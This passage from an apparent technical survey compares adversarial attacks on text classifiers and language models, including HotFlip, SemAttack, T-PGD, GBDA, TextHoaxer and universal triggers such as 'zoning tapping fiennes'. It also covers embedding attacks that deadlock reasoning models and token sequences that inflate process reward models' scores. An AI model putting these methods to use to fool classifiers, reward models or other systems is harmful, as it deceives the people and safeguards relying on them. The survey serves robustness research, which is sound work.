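The strict constraints account for part of the difference. A word-level network also has only one embedding for each word in its vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a character-level network computes an embedding for any string of letters, including misspellings, so the points an attacker can reach lie much closer together.

The first-order score is still used in 2026, including for purposes other than attacks. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose changes to a model's written reasoning that make the text less useful for training a copy. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each token contributes to an answer's reward. The gradient estimate needs only a single backward pass, whereas replacing the tokens one at a time would take a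 separate run of the reward model for each.

### When the first-order score misleads

The first-order score leaves out the curvature of the loss, so even its sign can be wrong. Suppose the classifier in the four-word example used the score x + 0.5y² instead of x, where x and y are the two coordinates. At "great", y is zero and the gradient is still (1, 0), so the first-order score of "fine" is still −0.2. But the actual score of "fine" is 0.8 + 0.405 = 1.205, which is higher than the score of "great". The estimate fails because "fine" differs from "great" mostly in the second coordinate, where the gradient at "great" is zero.

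The score can also be much too small. If a two-label classifier is 99% certain, the loss is nearly flat, so lowering the raw score by 6 is estimated to raise the loss by only 0.06. The change actually reduces the probability to 20% and raises the loss from 0.01 to 1.62. This error is less serious because it can leave the ranking of the candidates unchanged.

One way to reduce the error is to consider only nearby tokens, as *GlitchMiner* (2024) does when searching for tokens that make a language model malfunction. But nearby tokens may have little effect, which is a drawback for an attacker.

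Another way is to use the score only to make a shortlist, then run the model on each candidate. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which describes another attack on search systems, found that the token with the highest gradient score was the best swap only 9% of the time, but the best swap was among the top ten 58% of the time. A random guess from a vocabulary the size of BERT's would be right about once in 30,000 tries, so the score is informative but can't reliably identify the best swap by itself. The paper also recommends taking the shortlist from all positions in the text. A common version of HotFlip picks one position at random, and if no candidate there helps, it may pick the same position again and repeat the same tests.

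The gradient can also mislead because someone has tampered with it. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes classifiers altered so that their gradients highlight unimportant words. When the gradients pointed to the first word of the text, HotFlip usually replaced that word first and wasted a swap. It needed only one swap for 31.7% of texts against the original sentiment classifier, but two swaps for 31.4% of texts against the altered one. A high number of swaps therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, since a search that ignores the gradient might succeed with fewer.

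The formula also doesn't directly apply to a replacement word that splits into more tokens than the original, because it exchanges one embedding for another. HotFlip treats an inserted character as a series of swaps, because every later character in the word moves along by one place. For long insertions, this means adding many estimates, each with its own error.

### What robustness to perturbations implies about words

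A defender can use embedding perturbations to prove something about words, without having to convert any vector back into text. Let A be the set of embeddings of every text that the permitted swaps can produce, and let R be a region that contains all of A. If the classifier gives the correct label y everywhere in R, it also does so everywhere in A:

A ⊆ R and f(Z) = y for every Z in R ⇒ f(Z) = y for every Z in A

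Certified training relies on this argument to produce classifiers with a guarantee against word swaps.

The argument works only if the region contains the permitted words. In the four-word example with the original score x, suppose the permitted words are "great", "superb" and "fine". The score is at least 0.7 everywhere within 0.3 of "great", so the classifier is robust in that region. But the region contains no other word, so this result doesn't show whether the classifier is robust to swaps. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that the same problem affects training on embedding perturbations, because real substitutions often move the embeddings further than the training budget allows.

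The converse is false, because a classifier can be robust to every permitted word and still fail inside the region. A circle of radius 1 around "great" contains all three permitted words, which score 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 and so keep the positive label. But it also contains the point (0.5, 0), where the label is negative. Finding an embedding-space adversary therefore doesn't prove that a word-substitution attack exists.

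The shape of the region matters too. The triangle with the three permitted words at its corners leaves out (0.5, 0), and the lowest score anywhere in it is 0.8, so the proof succeeds. Many verification methods use boxes instead because they are easier to calculate with. Interval bound propagation, for example, starts from the lowest and highest value of each coordinate and calculates the range of possible values after each layer. Such a box also contains combinations of coordinates that belong to no word. If the classifier's score were x + y and the label changed below 0.9, all three words would be safe, with scores of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.7. But the corner (0.8, 0) of the box would score only 0.8, so the proof would fail.

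Yang and colleagues note that these methods are also hard to scale to large networks. They show that for a small number of swaps, it is feasible to check every version without using regions. With 50 synonyms for each of five words, only 25,251 of the 345 million versions have at most two swaps. The number grows quickly as more swaps are allowed, so this works only for small changes.

### Matching perturbations to word swaps in PerturbScore

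Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, tried to connect the two kinds of change by their effect. They wanted to find out how large an embedding perturbation has to be to disturb a classifier as much as a given set of word swaps. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Change some words of a text S to get S′, and measure how far the classifier's output moves: ‖f(S′) − f(S)‖ / (‖f(S′)‖ · ‖f(S)‖).
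2. Go back to the original embeddings and set a budget ε for the perturbation, starting at zero and rising in steps of 0.01.
3. For each budget, run projected gradient descent for up to 15 steps.
4. Stop when the perturbation moves the output by the same amount as the words did, to within 0.005, and record ε. Discard the pair if no match turns up, for instance because the perturbation has far too large an effect.

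The word changes came from TextFooler or from random replacement, and covered up to 30 words in an IMDB review and 15 in a news item. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary BERT classifier and one trained with FreeLB, which adds embedding perturbations during training. These are the shares of pairs that they discarded:

| Dataset | Word changes | BERT | BERT with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random | 11.8% | 10.5% |
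| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.2% | 14.4% |
| AG News | Random | 18.9% | 7.8% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 25.3% | 10.7% |

Li and colleagues discarded a quarter of the pairs for TextFooler's changes to news items (2,800, compared with 8,253 kept), although they call the discarded share small. All the correlations they report come from the pairs that matched, so the results may look better than they would for word changes in general.

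Among those pairs, common measures of how much a text has changed were only moderately related to ε, with Spearman rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.77 for the number of changed words, BERTScore and Universal Sentence Encoder similarity. A news item about a recall of Apple batteries shows why. Five swaps by TextFooler changed its label from "Sci/Tech" to "Business", while five random swaps left it at "Sci/Tech" with 90% confidence, yet the two versions had almost the same similarity scores.

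Li and colleagues then trained a network, the PerturbScorer, to predict ε from the original text with the new words written next to the old ones. Its predictions for unseen pairs had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 with the measured values. The network did not work as well on other kinds of text. When they trained it on news items and tested it on film reviews, the correlation was 0.64, about the same as for counting the changed words.

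The high correlations are weaker evidence of a link between vectors and words than they seem. The procedure picks ε to match the effect of the words on the output, so a network that predicts ε is mostly predicting how much damage the words do. That is useful, but the procedure never checks whether any word lies near the perturbed embeddings.

In the four-word example, replacing "great" with "fine" lowers the score by 0.2, and so does shifting "great" by −0.2 to the point (0.8, 0), so the two match by PerturbScore's standard. But the shift is only 0.2 long, while "fine" is 0.92 away from "great" in a very different direction, and the nearest word to (0.8, 0) is still "great". Two changes can have the same effect on the output even if no method of rounding leads from one to the other. Li and colleagues list among their limitations that a similar effect does not make the two kinds of perturbation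 the same.

### Measurements in language models from 2025 and 2026

The gap also appears in much larger models. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a single vector that stops a model from finishing its reasoning. They placed the vector before a mathematics problem and optimised it to make words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after each sentence. On 50 school-level problems, the vector raised the rate at which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached the 4,000-token limit from 2% to 100%.

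Replacing the trained vector with its nearest token removed the effect, and the attack's loss generally returned to about its level before training. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained two such vectors and tested points along the line between them. The loss was low near both ends, so the vectors tolerated small changes. When they replaced each point with its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends. They conclude that the distance to the nearest token is larger than the change the vector can tolerate.

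They then tried to make the vector more tolerant by adding random noise during training. The attack worked during training even with noise ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding entries, but rounding still removed the effect. One likely reason is that random noise seldom shifts the vector in a direction that matters much, while rounding makes one particular change that may. The attack also set no limit on the vector's length, so the vector could end up far from every token.

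Rounding during training did not help either. Every 300 steps, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector with that of the nearest token. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not get smaller. Using other distance measures and reducing the number of dimensions before rounding also failed. They finally changed the model instead of the text, storing the vector in the embedding table as the entry for the token "!!!!!". This removes the gap, but the attack works only if the victim installs the altered model.

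An attacker with room for many tokens can sometimes do better. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested models that score the steps of a mathematical argument. Adding a single optimised vector to flawed solutions substantially raised the rewards from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To attack with real tokens, they used a penalty that gradually forced each position to a single token. A sequence of 100 tokens raised the average reward from 0.24 to 0.95 on the problems used in the search, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on new problems. With 50 tokens, the reward on new problems rose by only 0.22.

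The same method hardly worked on two models with 7 billion parameters. The average reward from one rose from 0.29 to 0.35 at best, and the reward from the other fell from 0.66 to 0.44 with 100 tokens. Tiwari and colleagues tried the single free vector only on the smallest model, so it is unclear whether the larger ones resist such attacks in general or whether the effect was lost in the search for real tokens.

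## Methods that search among embeddings and still output words

An attack can search with gradients and still produce usable text if it converts its continuous values into words during the search and tests those words on the classifier. Four attacks do this at different stages. SemAttack moves every token to the nearest permitted word after each optimisation step. T-PGD carries the perturbed embeddings from one step to the next and uses a language model to decode words from a deeper layer. GBDA optimises the probability of each word at each position, then samples words from those probabilities. TextHoaxer also searches an embedding space, although its attacker sees only the classifier's labels.

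### SemAttack: the nearest permitted word after every step

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, build a candidate set for each word from typos, WordNet synonyms and BERT's vectors. They collected about 2.2 million vectors by running BERT on up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 words. A word's vector depends on the sentence, and so do its neighbours, so "experienced" can become "encountered" in "what I've experienced here" and "skilled" in "experienced sales rep". The three sources supply about 12 candidates per word, compared with 48 for BERT-Attack.

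The attack then repeats two steps up to 100 times:

1. Adjust the perturbation e* by gradient descent to reduce ‖e*‖ + c · g(x′). Here g(x′) is the margin by which the classifier still prefers the correct label for the current text x′, and c is a weight.
2. Add e* to the original embeddings and replace each token with the candidate closest to the result. These words are the new x′.

The perturbation carries over between rounds, so small steps can add up until a different word is nearest. In the earlier four-word example, rounding never produced "fine", but if the candidate set leaves out "awful", "fine" becomes the nearest word once the shift exceeds 2.125. The term ‖e*‖ penalises such long shifts, so c must be large enough to outweigh it. Wang and colleagues set c to 100 for Yelp reviews and 10,000 for sentence pairs.

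They attacked a BERT classifier that predicts the star rating of Yelp reviews, from one to five, with full access to its gradients:

| Attack and candidates | Any wrong rating | Opposite end of the scale | Words changed (any wrong rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.5% | 24.0% | 14.9% |
| SemAttack, typos | 42.4% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 84.6% | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| SemAttack, BERT neighbours | 91.3% | 79.7% | 4.7% |
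| SemAttack, all three | 97.6% | 93.8% | 4.3% |

The first column of results is a lenient test, since a four-star review that the classifier calls five-star counts as a success. Moving the classifier's rating to the opposite end of the scale is much harder. SemAttack still succeeded 93.8% of the time on that test, but it changed 10.2% of the words. Some of these changes are misspellings, so the row for BERT neighbours better shows the effect of word substitution alone.

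In a test with 50 original and 50 altered reviews, people chose the correct rating 95.6% of the time for the originals and 93.9% for the altered texts. But they chose only between the true rating and the false one the attack targeted, usually the opposite extreme, so a review could lose much of its meaning and still be rated correctly. On a scale of 1 to 5, annotators rated the language 3.52 for SemAttack and 3.51 for BERT-Attack.

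SemAttack succeeds much less often without the victim's gradients. Wang and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the victim's probabilities, attacked that model and tried the resulting texts on the victim. Success on Yelp fell from 97.6% to 67.5%, below BERT-Attack at 95.4% and TextFooler at 84.7%. SemAttack used the same candidates in both tests, so its 30-point fall must come from differences between the imitation and the victim. Wang and colleagues point to BERT-Attack's larger candidate set, which may explain why BERT-Attack did better.

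### T-PGD: reading words off a hidden layer

T-PGD, the attack that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs only the victim's labels. The attacker trains a BERT classifier of their own, the proxy, and takes all gradients from it. The attack then works as follows:

1. Hide one random word of the text behind a mask, look up the embeddings and add a little random noise.
2. Run the perturbed embeddings through the first m layers of the proxy.
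3. Apply BERT's masked-language-model output layer to the resulting vectors. This layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score at each position, and the highest-scoring tokens form a text.
4. If the text is new and more similar to the original than every earlier attempt, send it to the victim. Stop if the label is wrong, similarity is above a minimum and no word has become its antonym.
5. Otherwise run the remaining layers of the proxy, compute the gradient and take a projected gradient step. Return to step 2 with the perturbed embeddings, not with those of the decoded words.

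Step 5 keeps the perturbed embeddings, so shifts too small to change any word accumulate until the output layer predicts a different token. BERT has already mixed context into the vectors that layer receives, so the prediction depends on the whole sentence and not just on which embedding is nearest.

The words T-PGD decodes may not have the same effect as the embedding perturbation, so it produces many texts and tests them until one works.

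Choosing a deeper layer for m keeps the text closer to the original, but the attack succeeds less often. Yuan and colleagues used layer 10 for SST-2, layer 11 for MNLI and layer 7 for AG News. They also added a reconstruction term to the loss, which penalises perturbations that make the original text hard to recover.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) uses a similar idea against search systems. It trains a separate network to recover a document's tokens from the search model's vectors, instead of using BERT's output layer.

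### How much of T-PGD's success comes from gradients

Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 SST-2 sentences that the victim had classified correctly. These are the results for a BERT victim:

| Attack | Success | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 75.1% | 0.83 |
| TextFooler | 85.4% | 0.81 |
| Particle swarm | 85.6% | 0.75 |
| BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| GBDA | 57.2% | 0.64 |
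| T-PGD | 97.0% | 0.92 |

T-PGD still succeeded 93.3% of the time when the proxy was trained on IMDB reviews instead of SST-2, and 97.3% of the time against XLNet, a different kind of language model. Using a proxy that, like the target, was a BERT model trained on SST-2 might have made the attack easier, but it is not the main explanation for the high success rate. Similarity was less consistent: on AG News, T-PGD's texts for BERT scored only 0.75, below those of TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

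To find out what the gradients contribute, Yuan and colleagues replaced the perturbations with random noise of the same mean and variance. The attack still succeeded on 47.5% of sentences, with a similarity of 0.79. Against the other three victim models, it succeeded on 49.9% to 56.6% of sentences.

This rate is surprisingly high, because random changes to embeddings barely affect a classifier directly. The decoding step probably explains it. Noise makes the output layer pick different words, the mask also introduces a new word, and some of these words change the victim model's prediction by chance. A run with the mask but no noise would have separated the two effects. Using gradients still doubles the success rate and keeps the texts closer to the originals, but the predictions for nearly half of the sentences could be flipped without them.

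In another test, Yuan and colleagues removed the reconstruction term. The attack's success rate against BERT rose to 100%, but similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the average number of added grammatical errors rose from 0.62 to 1.45. As they increased the term's weight, the success rate kept falling, while similarity rose at first and then fell, so a higher weight helps preserve meaning only up to a point.

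Human judgments were less favourable than the similarity scores would suggest. Three people labelled 100 original sentences, 100 texts from BERT-Attack and 100 from T-PGD, in mixed order. They chose the original label for 92% of the unaltered sentences, 68% of T-PGD's texts and 48% of BERT-Attack's, which is no better than guessing between two labels.

If these rates hold for all successful texts, about 66 of every 100 T-PGD attacks produced a proper adversarial example, compared with 43 for BERT-Attack. Each rate comes from only 100 texts, so it could be off by nine or ten points, but the difference between the two attacks is larger than that.

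T-PGD also needs more queries. Against XLNet on SST-2, it averaged 211 per sentence, compared with 67 for BERT-Attack and 97 for TextFooler, though it changed fewer words (14.8%, compared with 23.8% and 20.2%). Limiting the search to 500 steps cut this to about 90 queries, with a success rate of 89.3%. The steps run on the attacker's own model, so they take computing time but no queries.

### GBDA: a probability for every word

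In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) present GBDA, an attack that searches for a probability distribution from which many perturbed texts can be drawn, rather than for a single text. Its table Θ has one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary, which comes to about 600,000 numbers for a 20-token text. Applying softmax to row i gives the probabilities of all tokens at position i.

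At the start, the entries for the original tokens are set to 12 or 15, and all others are zero. With a vocabulary of 30,522, this gives each original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively.

An attacker would like to raise the chance that a text drawn from the table misleads the classifier. But drawing a word is an all-or-nothing event, and a tiny change to Θ usually leaves the drawn word the same, so there is no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the draw with a smooth approximation:

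π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

Each gᵢⱼ is random noise, equal to −log(−log u) for a random number u between 0 and 1. Adding this noise to a row of Θ and picking the token with the highest total selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The formula replaces that single choice with a set of weights, and the temperature T controls how close the weights come to selecting just one token.

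Suppose the totals for "great" and "fine" are 2 and 1 and no other word matters. At T = 1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 0.1 they are 0.99995 and 0.00005.

The classifier receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. In the four-word example, the weights at T = 1 give the point (0.95, 0.24), which lies between "great" (1, 0) and "fine" (0.8, 0.9). This point changes smoothly with Θ, so gradients can flow back to the table.

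GBDA minimises the sum of three quantities: the margin by which the classifier prefers the correct label, the text's improbability under a language model, and one minus the BERTScore similarity to the original. It runs for 100 rounds with ten noisy samples in each. It then draws real tokens from the table, up to 100 times, until a text misleads the classifier. Some draws fail because the classifier now receives single words instead of the mixtures used during optimisation.

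Converting tokens to text can also undo an attack. If GBDA picks the tokens "jui" and "cy", the text reads "juicy", which the tokeniser may then split into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail. They computed their results on the re-tokenised text.

They also tested an attacker who sees only labels. The attacker optimises the table against a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the same task, then tries up to 1,000 draws from it on the victim. The results table gives BERT's accuracy before and after both attacks. For MNLI, the attack changed only the second sentence of each pair.

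| Dataset | Before | With gradients | Similarity | Labels only | Similarity | Queries (labels only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 3.5% | 0.80 | 8.8% | 0.69 | 107 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.4% | 0.94 | 2.6% | 0.83 | 43 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 1.8% | 0.96 | 8.5% | 0.92 | 116 |
| MNLI | 84.6% | 5.5% | 0.82 | 2.3% | 0.75 | 37 |

On Yelp and MNLI, the attacker without gradients did better, probably because of the extra draws.

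It is less clear how many of these texts are valid. When Guo and colleagues asked people which of two snippets had been altered, people chose correctly 76% of the time for GBDA and 78% for the attack BAE. This test measures how noticeable the changes are, so it doesn't show whether the texts kept their original labels.

Some of the printed examples are doubtful. In one, replacing "no" with "varying" in "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" changes the classifier's answer from "contradiction" to "entailment". The new sentence arguably follows from the premise, which mentions official limits "where available", so the new answer may be right.

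### Why GBDA scores 57% in one paper and 96% in another

Yuan and colleagues report far lower success rates for GBDA than the original paper does. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives a third set of results, for GBDA run with full access to BERT's gradients but allowed to change at most 25% of the words. The original paper's success rates are calculated from the accuracies above.

| Where tested | Attacker sees | AG News | MNLI | SST-2 |
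|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GBDA paper | Gradients | 96.3% | 93.5% | – |
| Original GBDA paper | Labels | 90.7% | 97.3% | – |
| *TextGrad* | Gradients | 70.3% | 93.4% | 85.7% |
| T-PGD paper | Labels | 77.7% | 61.3% | 57.2% |

Access to gradients explains part of the difference. On SST-2, GBDA succeeded 85.7% of the time with gradients and a word limit, but only 57.2% with only labels. Yet the original GBDA paper reports high success with only labels too, so other differences must matter. The success of a label-only attack depends on the model the attacker optimises against, the number of draws and the weight on similarity.

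Guo and colleagues found that the attack transferred better to other models when similarity was given a lower weight, and less well when the models were trained on different data. When they optimised against a BERT model trained on Yelp and attacked one trained on IMDB, the IMDB model's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 15.4%, a success rate of 83%.

In the T-PGD comparison, GBDA changed 45% of the words when attacking XLNet and still succeeded only 56.6% of the time. This suggests that the table it had optimised was a poor match for the victim model. The comparison shows that GBDA can do badly in a label-only setting, but it doesn't establish that drawing from a distribution is a weaker approach than decoding a hidden layer.

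### TextGrad: real words inside the search

Hou and colleagues also built an attack, TextGrad, that keeps GBDA's probabilities but gives the classifier only real texts, not mixtures of word embeddings. It has one probability for changing each position and another for each candidate word there. At every step, it draws 20 texts from these probabilities, computes gradients on them and uses the average to update the probabilities. The candidates come from a masked language model, as in BERT-Attack, so its table of probabilities is much smaller than GBDA's. An attack took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 11.4 for GBDA.

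The TextGrad experiments include a comparison with a greedy search that uses the same candidates but no gradients. Against BERT, TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% of SST-2 sentences and the greedy search on 87.8%. On AG News the rates were 74.5% and 60.4%. Across five datasets, TextGrad's advantage ranged from 2.5 to 14 percentage points. Gradients therefore help when the candidates are fixed, but by much less than a direct comparison of published attacks would suggest.

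### TextHoaxer: searching with labels alone

All of these attacks need gradients from some model. Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, published in 2022, do without them. Their attacker has no proxy and sees only the victim's labels, so the attack runs backwards. It starts with a text that already misleads the classifier and tries to make it more like the original:

1. Replace words with random synonyms until the label changes.
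2. Represent the difference between the two texts as a table of vectors, one per word, in a counter-fitted embedding space.
3. Add a random table of the same shape. Turn the result into words by giving each position its nearest synonym, starting with the largest shifts and stopping as soon as the label is wrong.
4. Compare the new text's similarity to the original with that of the current text. If it is higher, move the table in the random direction, and if it is lower, move it the other way.
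5. Shrink the table to discourage large and unnecessary changes, and repeat.

The comparison in step 4 serves as an estimate of the gradient of sentence similarity, not of the classifier's loss. The attack uses the classifier only to check whether a text is still misclassified. The success rate is therefore fixed in step 1, and it was the same for every attack that Ye and colleagues compared. On short film reviews, random synonyms reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.0%.

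TextHoaxer improves the quality of the texts. With 1,000 queries per review, it reached a similarity of 0.673 and changed 11.9% of the words, compared with 0.625 and 14.5% for a genetic algorithm. However, people who ranked the outputs of six attacks by similarity gave both methods an average rank of 3.39.

The estimate in step 4 is also crude because it relies on random directions. Liu, Xu and colleagues made this criticism in *SSPAttack* (2023) and swapped words directly instead. Their attack restores original words wherever the label stays wrong, then looks for closer synonyms for the rest. With the same starting texts and number of queries, it kept texts more similar to the originals than TextHoaxer's embedding-space search did, scoring 0.735 against 0.671 on short film reviews and 0.734 against 0.639 on AG News.

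### Newer attacks on classifiers

Two attacks from 2026 also search among words directly. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same kind of random adversarial text as TextHoaxer. It proposes one random synonym at a time, then decides whether to query the victim model with the result based on the text's similarity, its fluency and how often changes at that position have misled the victim before. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to a position it has already changed.

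With 50 queries per short film review, LBA changed 14.0% of the words and reached a similarity of 0.85, compared with 21.6% and 0.79 for TextHoaxer. With 150 queries, its similarity was almost the same as the best rival's (0.874), so the method helps most when queries are scarce.

Ten volunteers labelled texts from LBA, TextHoaxer and three other label-only attacks. On short reviews, they gave the original label to 70.4% of LBA's texts and 66.0% of TextHoaxer's. On long IMDB reviews, the figures were 90.6% and 88.6%. Review length made far more difference than which of these two attacks was used, perhaps because a long review still contains plenty of unaltered praise or criticism.

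The same random starting method also worked on large language models used as classifiers, though less often. Within 50 queries, it caused a version of GPT-4o to misclassify 71.7% of short film reviews.

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four of the attacker's own classifiers but no gradients, partly because different models split text into different tokens. It swaps words to lower the classifiers' combined confidence, then sends the ten most promising texts to the model under attack. It misled BERT on 70.2% of short film reviews, compared with 47.1% for TextFooler with 100 queries. On IMDB, it succeeded 99.1% of the time.

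### What each method gains and gives up

SemAttack limits its choice of replacements to small candidate sets to control meaning. This rules out most bad replacements, but the attack depends heavily on the victim model's gradients. T-PGD doesn't need those gradients and has a higher success rate than competing attacks on short reviews. However, it needs more queries, and people could no longer recognise a sentiment in about a third of its texts.

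Once GBDA has optimised its table, it can produce any number of candidate texts, which suits an attacker who has a similar model and can test many attempts. It needs about 1,000 forward and backward passes for each text it attacks, and it preserves meaning less well because any token in the vocabulary is a possible replacement. TextHoaxer needs the least access, but it gets no information about how close the classifier is to changing its answer, and simpler word-swap methods have since outperformed it.

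## Words that change a classifier's answer across many texts

The attacks described so far run a new search for each text, which can take hundreds or thousands of queries. But some words mislead a classifier on many texts, so an attacker who knows them can reuse them with few or no queries.

The term "universal" for such attacks comes from image recognition. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines a universal perturbation as a single small pattern that misleads a classifier on most images when added to them. The usual measure is the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. The strongest pattern in the survey's comparison reached more than 90% on each of five networks.

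For text, researchers use "universal" for three different things:

- A trigger is a fixed word or phrase that the attacker adds to every text.
- A replacement rule exchanges one expression for another wherever it occurs. For example, "good" before a noun always becomes "fantastic".
- A word with a high flip capability can take the place of some word in many texts, at a position that differs from text to text.

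A trigger leaves all the original words in place, but readers can easily notice it. A rule can preserve the meaning, but it applies only to texts that contain the expression it replaces. A single replacement word can go into any text, but it may change the meaning.

### Triggers

*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for words that mislead a classifier when added to the start of any news item. The search starts with random words in front of a training text. It computes the gradient at their embeddings, moves the embeddings in that direction and replaces each with the nearest word in the vocabulary. It then repeats these steps with the new words in front of the next text.

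A single word, "abandonware", cut the accuracy of a recurrent network on AG News from 93% to 50%. This figure is for the most vulnerable of three networks:

| Network | No added words | 1 word | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads forwards, uses its final state | 93.4% | 49.7% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Reads forwards, averages over all positions | 92.8% | 87.9% | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| Reads in both directions | 93.2% | 89.1% | 28.5% | 25.0% |

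AG News has four labels with equal numbers of test texts, so a classifier that gave every text the same label would score 25%. With three or more trigger words, all three networks scored close to 25%. The first network labelled most texts as science and technology, and its trigger words included "supercookies" and "virtualisation".

Position also mattered. The first network's accuracy was 88.7% with one word added at the end of the text and 92% with one added in the middle. Adding five random words lowered accuracy by only about five points, so the effect depends on which words the attacker adds.

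Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, search for a trigger t that minimises the average loss for a wrong label ỹ chosen in advance:

min over t of the average of L(f(t; x), ỹ) over all texts x

Here "t; x" means the trigger followed by the text. The search starts with a neutral trigger such as "the the the". It puts this in front of a batch of texts, averages the gradients and computes the first-order score of every token in the vocabulary at each trigger position. It then runs the classifier on the most promising tokens, keeps the best and repeats with a new batch.

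To rule out trivial triggers such as "amazing", Wallace and colleagues excluded every word on a list of sentiment words from the search. The search then returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a recurrent network's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%. In the other direction, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

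Single words had an even larger effect on SNLI, where the classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced one classifier's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% on pairs where the second sentence originally followed from the first. That example is doubtful because "nobody" can negate the sentence, which may make "contradiction" a reasonable answer. But adding "championship", which doesn't negate anything, reduced accuracy to 0.8%. Pairs that already contradicted each other were much harder to attack, and the most damaging word listed for the same classifier reduced accuracy only from 86.3% to 73.3%.

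### Choosing the words of a trigger

Wallace and colleagues also tried the method of stepping along the gradient and taking the nearest word, and found that the first-order score worked faster. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, give a more detailed comparison. They put three-word triggers in front of positive sentences from film reviews:

| How the words were chosen | Trigger | Accuracy |
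|---|---|---|
| No trigger | – | 91.0% |
| Nearest words after a small gradient step | not its forefront | 68.0% |
| Most frequent words in negative reviews | bad, much, characters | 38.1% |
| By hand | bad bad bad | 37.8% |
| Random candidates, tested on the classifier | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% |
| First-order score | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% |

The nearest-word method did worse than writing "bad" three times, another example of the discretisation gap. Behjati and colleagues got much better results with nearest words, possibly because they took larger steps and kept revising the trigger over many texts.

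Candidates chosen at random did almost as well as those chosen by the first-order score, because the search ran the classifier on them and kept the most damaging. The vocabulary has so many openly negative words that a random search finds some quickly.

Arockiaraj and colleagues wanted more natural trigger phrases, so they allowed only common sequences of parts of speech and penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. One result was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and accuracy fell as low as 4%. A person who reads this phrase before a favourable sentence could reasonably call the whole text negative or mixed, so many of these successes may not be adversarial examples. This problem shows why Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words.

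*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) introduced an earlier attack, NUTS, which also generates more natural phrases, but in later tests it succeeded much less often than ordinary triggers. Fixed phrases still work on newer models. *FlipJev* (2026) attacks models that give answers of a fixed type, such as yes or no. One phrase per dataset changed the answer on 43% of unseen documents across nine datasets, compared with 32% for a separate search on each document with 2,000 queries.

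### Replacement rules

In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a method for finding replacement rules. As Arockiaraj and colleagues describe it, the method generates paraphrases of each text until one changes the model's answer. It then turns the differences into general rules, such as replacing "what" with "which" before a noun. After discarding rules that change the meaning, it picks a small set that together affect as many texts as possible. Finally, a person decides which rules reveal real bugs.

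*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, calls a rule's success rate its flip rate and reports that rules found this way had higher flip rates than rules written by experts. Unlike a trigger, which applies to every text, a rule applies only to texts that contain a particular expression, so its flip rate can overstate its overall effect. If a rule changes the answer on 10% of the texts it applies to, but only 5% of all texts contain the expression, it misleads the classifier on 0.5% of all texts.

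A substitution rule that preserves meaning in one text may change it in another. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) lists rules that changed a classifier's answer, each replacing an adjective before a noun. Replacing "small" with "tiny" usually preserves the meaning, but another rule replaces "first" with "second", which can change it.

### Flip capability and robustness

Xu and colleagues started from the observation that many successful adversarial examples from existing attacks differ from the original text by a single word. On the short film reviews in MR, these made up 49% of the successes of TextFooler and 66% of those of CLARE, an attack that uses a masked language model. The same words also recurred across examples. For instance, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news. Xu and colleagues published the final version of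 their study in *Expert Systems* in July 2025.

Their two measures describe this weakness for a whole classifier. Let D be the set of texts that the classifier labels correctly and V its vocabulary. For a text x and a word w, try w in place of each word of x in turn. Let A(x, w) be 1 if the label changes for at least one position, and 0 if it never does. The flip capability of w is the share of texts it can change:

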